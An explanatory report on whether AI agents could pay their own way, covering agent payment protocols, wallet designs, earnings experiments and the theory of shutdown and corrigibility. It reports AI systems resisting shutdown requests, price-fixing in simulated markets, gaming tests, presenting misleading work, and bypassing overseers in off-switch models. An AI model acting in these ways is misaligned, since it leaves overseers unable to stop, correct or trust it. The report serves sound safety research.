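Some agents cannot copy all of themselves. Qu and colleagues describe an agent transferring its code, keys and memory to a new machine, but an agent that rents its language model from a company does not have the model to transfer. All its copies would depend on that company, which could cut them off at the same time. In its tests of self-replication, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separately tests whether an agent can obtain its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also tests whether an agent can set itself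 up on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and stay out of human control for long periods. An agent built on a freely downloadable model would already have the weights, but it would have to pay for hardware that can run them.

### How software pays

An AI agent has no legal identity to show a bank, so Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency, which some sellers of computing and model access already accept. Companies have also built several payment systems for AI agents, but most are designed to let an agent spend money on someone else's behalf.

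Under AP2, Google's standard, the permission the Lisbon traveller signed is called a "mandate". Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passwordless sign-in. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes the agents as paying "under delegated authority". OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a system called ACP, which lets an assistant complete a purchase during a conversation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that ACP's payment tokens expire and restrict the agent to a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session.

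x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, works differently. In 1997 the engineers who were building the web reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required". As Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* recounts, it went unused because card companies charged fixed fees that made very small payments uneconomic. Newer blockchains can settle a payment for a fraction of a cent. When a program using x402 requests some data, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The program repeats its request with a signed payment attached, and a third company checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. Up to April 2026, Visa counted about $15 million in 109.6 million payments, after excluding test and sham transactions, which is about 14 cents each.

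How much control an agent has depends on who holds the key that signs its payments, not on the x402 standard. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* are delegated spending, because Coinbase keeps the keys on its own systems, never shows them to the language model, and enforces limits on each transaction and session. An agent that signed the same x402 payment with a key sealed in hardware would have factual control.

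A limit set in one system also may not apply in another. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) examines how payment standards for agents work with crypto wallets, and notes that one standard, x402, accepts some permissions that a program can use more than once. If a user's mandate allows one purchase but her wallet signs a reusable permission, the mandate protects her only if someone enforces it when the payment is made.

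*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that most agents that use blockchains still have preset spending limits and lists of approved actions. AI agents also make up little of the traffic on x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) traced $52.7 million in x402 payments. He then excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by AI agents. His method treats a payer that always pays the same price as an ordinary script, so it may miss agents that keep buying one service.

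Large companies are preparing for much more. When the Linux Foundation (2026) took over x402 in July, Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services were among the 40 members of the new body that runs it.

### Who keeps the surplus

If an agent earns more than it spends and makes copies of itself, its developer has to decide in advance where the extra money goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Suppose there are 100 copies, each with a surplus of $100 a week.

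With *independent wallets*, each copy keeps everything it earns. The developer receives nothing and cannot stop a copy by taking its money.

With a *shared wallet*, all the copies pay into and draw from one fund that the developer set up. The fund grows by $10,000 a week, and the developer can take the profits or stop the copies by emptying it. This is close to delegated spending, unless the copies move the money elsewhere first.

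With *dual wallets*, each copy has a private wallet for its own costs. When the balance passes a set level, the copy sends part of its surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. If the copies send half their surplus, the developer receives $5,000 a week but has no access to the money that keeps the copies running.

Qu and colleagues expect shared and dual wallets to appear before independent ones, because the developer earns money from them. A dual wallet gives the developer no way to shut the agent off, but some developers might still prefer it to a shared wallet. Platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that depends less on any one platform is a more reliable source of income. A more cautious developer would keep the shared wallet in case the agent started losing money or breaking the law and they needed to stop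 it.

Some people will not be looking for profit. Qu and colleagues compare them to the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web, who released their inventions partly as experiments.

A developer can also lose control by accident. Hu and Fangting describe owners who hold the master keys, set the agent's objective and collect the surplus. If such an owner dies or loses the keys, nothing on the blockchain records the change and the agent keeps trading. An agent with a shared wallet could then gain factual control of the money without anyone deciding to give it that control.

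### What competition does to the profits

The main economic objection to the idea that independent AI agents could get rich is that anyone could launch one. Suppose the agent in the earlier example improves enough to complete half of its 20 jobs a week. At $100 a job, it earns $1,000 a week, spends $260 and keeps $740, or about $38,000 a year. Other people notice and launch similar agents that offer the same work for $90, then $80. Prices can keep falling until they reach $26, where ten completed jobs just cover the costs. An agent that completes only eight jobs would start losing money once the price fell below $32.50.

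Economists call this free entry. The money goes to customers through lower prices, though some may go to whoever owns the things that agents need and nobody can quickly make more of. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) lists land, energy connections and specialised computing capacity among them. It adds that a fixed stock of computers earns its owner a lasting profit only if demand keeps up with the amount of computing they can deliver.

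*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) found some of this price pressure in a simulated market where language models bid for work. When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another. Prices stayed lower than when bids were secret, and the agents spent less time training to improve their skills. In a comparison of eight models, the winning bids of the model that won the most work averaged 55% of the customer's budget, while the other models' averages ranged from 73% to 87%. However, the number of agents was fixed and their rewards did not subtract running costs, so the simulation could not show whether profits would fall to zero.

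Free entry is a stronger argument against agents getting rich than against their surviving, because an agent with no profit can still pay its bills. A human owner has little reason to keep running an agent that earns him nothing, but an agent with its own wallet needs no one's permission to keep running at break-even. It would be vulnerable to bad luck, though, because it could not build up savings.

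Agents that earn a lot before competitors arrive could last much longer. If the agent in the example saved $740 a week for a year, it could pay its bills for almost three more years without working. With about $270,000 invested at 5% a year, it could pay its $260 weekly bills from the interest indefinitely. That is a small sum for a large company, but it would make this agent independent of its operator and customers, if someone would hold the investment for it.

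### Niches, falling costs and crime

In reply to doubts about self-funding, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time. It could specialise in a narrow kind of work, or run only when work is available. Chiu and colleagues' simulations offer some support. In a market of 100 agents that acted at random, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work when each agent could do many jobs at once. Work was spread more evenly when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.70 with one type and 0.24 with 64. Reputation can therefore protect an established agent from newcomers, and a variety of jobs leaves room for specialists. But a profitable niche attracts imitators, and Qu and colleagues expect opportunities to fade.

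They also expect computing to get cheaper, which would make more kinds of work worth doing. This would help agents stay in operation more than it would help them accumulate money, because their competitors' costs would fall too. If the agent's weekly costs halved to $130, new competitors could push the price of a job down from $26 to $13. Some cheap computing may also not stay cheap. Wu reports that one network where independent operators sell computing for AI pays them 20 to 40 times as much in digital tokens as it earns from customers. An agent that relied on such a network could face a much larger bill when the subsidy ended.

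Crime is a more worrying way around the objection. Law-abiding developers will not compete to run a fraud, so its profits may last longer than those from honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to keep earning might turn to spam or phishing because these pay better, even if its developer never intended it. They think good safety training would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

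An agent could also take resources from its own operator, and market prices might partly discourage that. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. As agents throughout the economy divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable. The agents' objectives also include their firms' profits, so they have a reason to return to useful work.

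This restraint weakens if diversion makes an economy-wide disaster more likely, because the disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' reward for the unauthorised task. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates led to a single outcome with relatively little diversion. However, estimates from AI models are weak evidence about how AI agents will behave. The restraint would not apply to an agent that placed no value on its firm's profits.

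Competition might even favour agents that waste resources. The free-entry argument assumes that customers can recognise good value and that wasteful agents will lose business. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to help produce and promote more AI. In this model, machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that produce efficiently. Whether competition prevents this depends heavily on how well firms can see what their AI is doing.

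## What AI systems have earned so far

A large balance is weak evidence that an AI can support itself, because the money may not have come from customers. An AI that sells useful work gets paid by people who want the product and may come back for more. It can also get money from speculators who buy a digital token hoping its price will rise, or from people who buy a product mainly because an AI is selling it. Often the owner subsidizes the AI by paying its rent and computing bills. People also use AI systems to commit fraud and theft, but that money goes to the criminals directing them.

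Most real cases mix these sources. For example, an AI-run café may sell good coffee to customers who came because an AI runs it, while its owner pays for the premises.

### Work for freelance clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can do the kind of work that freelancers sell online. The test consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay. In one, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the results page of Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the test. The average cost was $633 because some projects were much larger.

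An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the next best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 8.3% and 6.3%.

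Some of this improvement came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In the newer tests, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

The index does not measure profit, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If Fable 5 attempted every project, and clients paid the freelancer's full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, it would earn about $100 per attempt at an average price of $633.

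| Agent | Projects passed | Average revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The testers set the newer limits high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so the agents probably spent less than this on average. The best agents may therefore already be close to breaking even on this work, or making a profit. The estimate assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That is uncertain, although the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer.

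A freelancer whose work was unacceptable five times out of six, however, would soon run out of clients. An agent would do better to take only the jobs it does well, such as the sound effects and logos that early agents sometimes managed, but to do that it must recognise its own failures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human reviewers, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had accepted 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model. A judge had to open the model itself to see that it was crude and misshapen.

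The test also doesn't require the agent to find a client. Scale Labs left out all work that involves direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

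### Simulated shops

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, tests whether agents can keep a business going. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Each task is easy, but a run lasted more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery schedule.

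Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version of the test, which simulates a year with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500, Futurism reported. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly eight times Claude's average.

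Newer models have not always done better. Fable 5 leads the Remote Labor Index, but according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, it underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines on a busy street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance is hard to compare with the earlier results because those agents had no rivals.

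The cartels also make these balances a poor guide to how much agents could earn legally. An agent can raise its score in a simulation by fixing prices, but its owner could be prosecuted if it did the same in a real market.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as letting an agent run a business with no human input. In practice, the two companies provided the space, and people restocked the shelves. The agent, a version of Claude, lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Weeks with a loss became rare in a second phase, according to IntuitionLabs.

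An office full of AI researchers is an unusual market, though, and the agents remained easy to exploit. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running a similar machine into giving away its entire stock. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines at AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help.

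Andon Labs then opened an ordinary shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026, with Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, as its manager. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, so Luna was spending their money on their behalf. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

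After five months, $60,000 was left. At that rate, it would last another seven or eight months, or somewhat longer if much of the early spending went on setting up. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the language model. The reporter was the only customer on a sunny afternoon, and had to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter. The clerk told another publication that it was almost as if he were running the shop alongside an AI with a checklist.

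The founders of Andon Labs hold the lease on Andon Market and the company legally employs the staff, although Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise the company. Andon Labs describes its shops as experiments, but they also bring it a lot of publicity. In September it announced a platform that lets other people have agents run their businesses. If the shop attracts customers for that platform, Andon Labs could sensibly keep paying for the shop even if Luna never makes a profit.

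The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, started with a budget of $21,000 in mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by 12 May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and Mona had spent more than $16,000. Mona had managed some difficult tasks, such as getting a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers, but it had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, because Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could consider.

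The café was still losing money in November. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the language model alone cost at least as much as the café took in. Sales averaged roughly $200 a day in the first few weeks. Ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match that, so sales have probably fallen since the café was new and in the news.

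### Small businesses on the internet

An agent that sells digital products has no rent, stock or staff to pay for. It still needs customers, and agents in several public experiments have found very few.

Running Unattended began in late September 2026 with $100, a limit of 60 days and a target of $10,000. A person owns the business, opened its accounts and supplied a prepaid card. An AI agent called Tally decides what to sell and what to charge. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* offered a $39 guide to running a similar agent, so Tally would need to sell 257 copies to reach the target. By the end of the second day, 24 people had visited the site and nobody had bought the guide.

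Two days are far too few to judge a business. But Tally had already come across another AI selling similar kits, and its website still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Tally's accounts also seem to omit the cost of the language model. They showed the whole $100 unspent after two days of work, so the owner was apparently paying for the model separately. If so, reaching the target wouldn't show that the business had covered its costs.

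*I gave my AI agent a single instruction* describes an agent whose owner told it to earn $100 by selling tools for software developers. After 68 days it had earned $54. The software ran day and night without crashing and kept publishing material, but hardly anyone who read it bought anything.

That comes to about 79 cents a day, which buys little computing. *How much did it cost to run me for 72 hours?* (Zac, 2026) gives figures for another agent, which was trying to earn $100. Its working sessions used between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens each, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so each cost between 15 cents and $3. On 79 cents a day, an agent could afford about five of the cheapest sessions a day, or one of the most expensive every four days.

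Some agents have sold more. In one experiment, downloads sold by an agent brought in several hundred dollars, but the owner approved its posts, advertised it in online communities and clicked through pages that block bots. Such agents often sell guides and templates to people who want to run their own agents. Buyers may find these products useful or may be curious about the experiment, and sales figures don't show which.

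Larger figures usually belong to a company. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* is an interview with Ben Cera, the founder of Polsia, a platform whose AI agents build and run online businesses for users. Polsia charges each user $50 a month and takes 20% of the business's revenue. Its income therefore comes largely from people who hope that an AI will make money for them. A user's business would need sales of $62.50 a month to cover Polsia's fees, but Polsia's revenue could grow quickly even if few of the businesses sold that much.

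### Tokens and gifts

The largest sums associated with AI agents have come from cryptocurrency. In 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, set up Truth Terminal, a language model that posts on the social network X. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, somebody else created a digital token called GOAT, based on a joke in Truth Terminal's posts. Truth Terminal promoted the token, its price rose sharply, and people sent more tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet. Within weeks, the holdings were worth over $1 million.

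A chatbot that posts jokes costs far less than that to run, so Truth Terminal could have covered its costs for years. But the money came from a gift followed by a speculative boom, and Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the posts. By the definitions used here, Truth Terminal was never a self-funding agent. Its wealth was also less certain than it looked, because a token's market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and selling a large holding drives the price down.

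The agents in Spore.fun had more control over their money because they kept their wallet keys in sealed hardware. Marvin Tong, a co-founder of the computing network Phala, launched the experiment in December 2024. An agent could produce a successor if traders bought its token and was supposed to shut down if they did not, so the experiment selected for agents that attracted speculators. This income is less dependable than income from a service such as bookkeeping, which customers need every month, because traders have no reason to keep buying a token once they stop expecting others to pay more for it.

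The design of the Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released through his company Conway in early 2026, comes closest to the break-even condition. The software creates its own wallet and pays for its servers and language model in a stablecoin. It switches to a cheaper model when money runs low and stops when the money is gone. Whoever starts a copy normally provides the first funds, and a person with full access to the machine may be able to copy the wallet's key. Conway sells the agents their computing, so it earns money from their starting funds even if they never find a customer. The design is therefore better evidence that people want to build self-funding agents than that the agents can cover their own costs.

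### Self-support by December 2026

No AI system is publicly known to have supported itself for months by selling useful work without a human sponsor. Truth Terminal had enough money but did not control it. The Spore.fun agents did control their money, which came from speculators rather than from selling useful work. Luna, Mona and Tally sell real products, but all three depend on their owners to pay at least some of their bills. People set up all these agents to seek money, so their earnings don't show whether an AI would seek money unprompted.

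The public record could be missing a self-funding agent. Someone with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet, since imitators would compete away the profits. Most of the well-documented cases are also publicity projects that their owners chose because they were interesting. A dull agent that converts files for a few hundred dollars a month might fund itself without anyone writing about it. On the other hand, people who sell agent software have good reason to advertise such a case, and the examples they do advertise tend to include an owner doing some of the work.

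AI systems' measured ability to do paid work is improving fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in eight months, doubling roughly every three months, though the larger budgets and better tools account for some of the gain. That pace cannot last long, because three more doublings would take the score past 100%. But just one more doubling, to a 32% success rate, would bring an agent's earnings to about $200 per attempt at the same average price, more than the $150 limit on Fable 5's spending.

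The shops show much less progress. Mona was still unprofitable after about seven months, and the main problem for both the café and the small online businesses was a lack of customers. The Remote Labor Index does not measure whether agents are getting better at finding customers, because it supplies every job. The first agent to support itself is therefore more likely to get its work from an existing marketplace, where clients post jobs and compare offers, than to attract people to its own shop or website.

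## What human control rests on once an AI can pay its own way

If an AI system covered its own costs, its operator could no longer stop it by refusing to pay. Whether she could still control it would depend on what had kept it under control before.

Control can rest on an AI's dependence on money, computing power, accounts or permission that the operator can withdraw. It can also rest on corrigibility, the AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown even where it could resist. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes a similar distinction between limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it is motivated to do. Suppose a firm wants to close down a travel assistant that sells itineraries. If the firm pays the assistant's bills, it can stop the assistant by closing the account, whatever the assistant's disposition. If the assistant is corrigible, the firm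 can tell it to stop.

### What money changes

Having its own money reduces an AI's dependence on its operator in some respects more than in others:

- *Funding.* The operator's refusal to pay no longer has any effect.
- *Hosting.* The AI still needs a machine. If it rents one itself, the power to switch it off passes from the operator to the hosting company.
- *Accounts.* The operator can still close accounts in her own name. The AI can replace some of them with services that accept digital currency, but not those that ask for proof of identity.
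- *Approval.* A payment that needs the operator's signature still needs it, but the AI may be able to buy the same thing from its own wallet.

An AI can have plenty of money and still be easy to stop. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain. On 2 August 2026, its deployer permanently gave up the power to change its rules. The operator can't rewrite those rules, but he can still halt the agent by stopping a program that produces proofs the blockchain requires, or by no longer using a key he controls to sign reports about the agent's environment. The agent would also halt if the blockchain failed or its wallet ran empty.

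*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the multi-university research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), distinguishes an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to withstand tampering and shutdown. It argues that a wallet gives an agent neither. A wallet lets software pay without waiting for a person, but conventional payment systems can do that too.

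An AI can escape its operators' control without having money. In July 2026, isolation failed to contain agents that had no funds of their own, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Corrigibility need not change when an AI gets money. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. A corrigible travel assistant would stop when asked, however much money it had, and would hand over the key to its wallet if the firm wanted it. Money becomes a problem when an AI is weakly corrigible or not corrigible at all, because it gives the AI more ways to avoid being stopped.

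### The off-switch game

One theory is that an AI would accept shutdown if it wanted what was best for people and knew it might be wrong about what that was. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot is considering an action on behalf of a human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

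Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the person who can switch it off with probability 0.9, and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 on average. If the robot waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9 on average. A robot that cares only about her interests should leave the off switch working, because she uses it only when that helps her.

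Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the human and p(U) is the probability that she allows it. In the example, Δ is 9 − 7, or 2. They prove that with a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

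Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

Once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, the robot does better by acting without her.

If the human blocks a good action with probability b and allows a bad one with probability m, waiting for her decision is worth 9 − 9b − 2m, while acting without asking is worth 7. If she allowed everything, the robot would do equally well by asking or acting. If she blocked more than 22% of good actions, it would do better by bypassing her. Claude Code users turned down 3% of permission requests, and testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. If the human made mistakes at those rates, waiting would be worth 7.01, so careless approval also removes most of the robot's reason to ask.

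The robot has a reason to wait for her only if it is uncertain. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, waiting would be worth only 10 × (1 − e), and any chance that she would make a mistake would be a reason to bypass her. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer him an off switch. But a wrongly confident AI would treat adults the same way. Making the AI very uncertain also has a drawback, because it would no longer know which actions were worth proposing.

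*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes. The robot's choice depends on five statistics, so the basic logic does not rely on the kinds of error in the original paper.

### Why an uncertain AI might still not defer

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

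Money could weaken an AI's deference by letting it buy information it might otherwise have to ask a human for. Suppose the human in the example errs 5% of the time, which makes waiting for her worth 8.45. If the AI could buy a test that errs only 2% of the time, following the test would be worth 8.78 minus its price.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two other reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn the human's actual preferences. For example, if a manager had told staff to approve everything, their approval would reveal little about what the staff wanted.

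The off switch also has to work when the designers have made a serious mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that it may not in the original model, a game based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). If a programming error made the robot certain that its action was good, it would lose its reason to wait when the human most needed to stop it. The paper proposes a small, simple shutdown module that people could check rigorously and that would work despite large errors elsewhere in the system.

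An AI may also know things that its user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI that has some code for deleting a user's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

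| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The AI therefore bypasses a rational user in this example, even though it wants exactly what she wants.

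The AI could always defer if it could tell the human everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues also prove that partial remedies, such as giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange short messages, can make the AI defer less. The problem could be severe for an agent that ran a business alone for months, since its owner would know very little about what it was doing.

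*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will mostly treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument from uncertainty hardly applies. It also discusses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

### Whether competent agents will resist shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that these requirements conflict under six assumptions. If the agent expects to prefer what happens when it stays on, it will try to prevent the button press. If it expects to prefer what happens when it is off, it will try to press the button itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper,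 notes that the assumptions seem modest and that related results support a similar conclusion.

Thorstad disputes one of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. He compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request to stop can change its preferences, either because the request suggests something has gone wrong or because the agent cares about doing as people ask.

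This is a good reply if the agent already has some respect for people's wishes. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must give a reason to think this respect will be absent, but he does not show that developers can reliably produce it. A firm that wants to stop a misbehaving sales agent would reasonably want evidence that the agent respects people's wishes.

### Building in deference

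Some researchers try to make an AI defer without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The objectives are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. If deferring were worth 1,000 points and everything else together at most 900, the agent would always defer.

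The proof holds only if there is a limit on how much the task can be worth. If an agent's reward were its profit, without limit, a large enough profit could outweigh any fixed number of points for deferring. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes avoiding this by valuing obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely more than any task. A developer could also cap the agent's reward, so that earning more than, say, $1,000 a week brought no further benefit.

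Nayebi requires any successors an agent creates to obey shutdown commands too, which would matter a great deal if an agent used its earnings to copy itself. He shows that small errors in learning the objectives lead to only a limited chance of failure. But if an attacker can modify the agent freely, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, so people could certify its behaviour only over a limited number of steps.

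In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designs a safety layer that makes an agent accept changes to its goals, and proves that it works in a large class of non-hostile environments. The agent has an incentive to protect the main parts of this layer. Hostile forces could still break it, and thieves have a reason to try if the agent holds a lot of money.

Another idea is to train agents not to care how long they run. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid world while having no preference between longer and shorter games. Thorstad describes a similar game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to extend it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game to collect more coins, but a neutral one does so only some of the time, even when this means missing many coins. Thorstad calls this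 loss of performance a high "safety tax".

A self-funding agent with no preference about how long it ran would be as willing to let its server rental lapse as to renew it. This would make it easy to stop, but it could also end the agent's whole business, so anyone who wanted a steady income from it would probably choose a different design.

Conitzer explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI would do useful work only while it couldn't reach its own off switch. Its designers would keep it in a weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, and arrange things so that any dangerous ability would let it quickly escape the weak enclosure and reach the switch. If the AI became more capable than they expected, it would turn itself off.

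Conitzer is far from sure this would work. The AI might gather resources to ensure it stayed off, or people might keep strengthening the inner enclosure because they wanted the AI's work. If the designers counted gaining control of money as one of the dangerous abilities, the design would stop an AI from becoming self-funding by accident, but nobody could use it to build a self-funding agent on purpose.

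### How current models respond when told to stop

Current AI models usually stop when an authorised person tells them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and having the models continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% during recorded sessions with real developers.

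Failure rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% of requests during command-line tasks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 0.3% in any of the three settings. Uncertainty about who had sent the request explains only some of the failures, since about 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task. When told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

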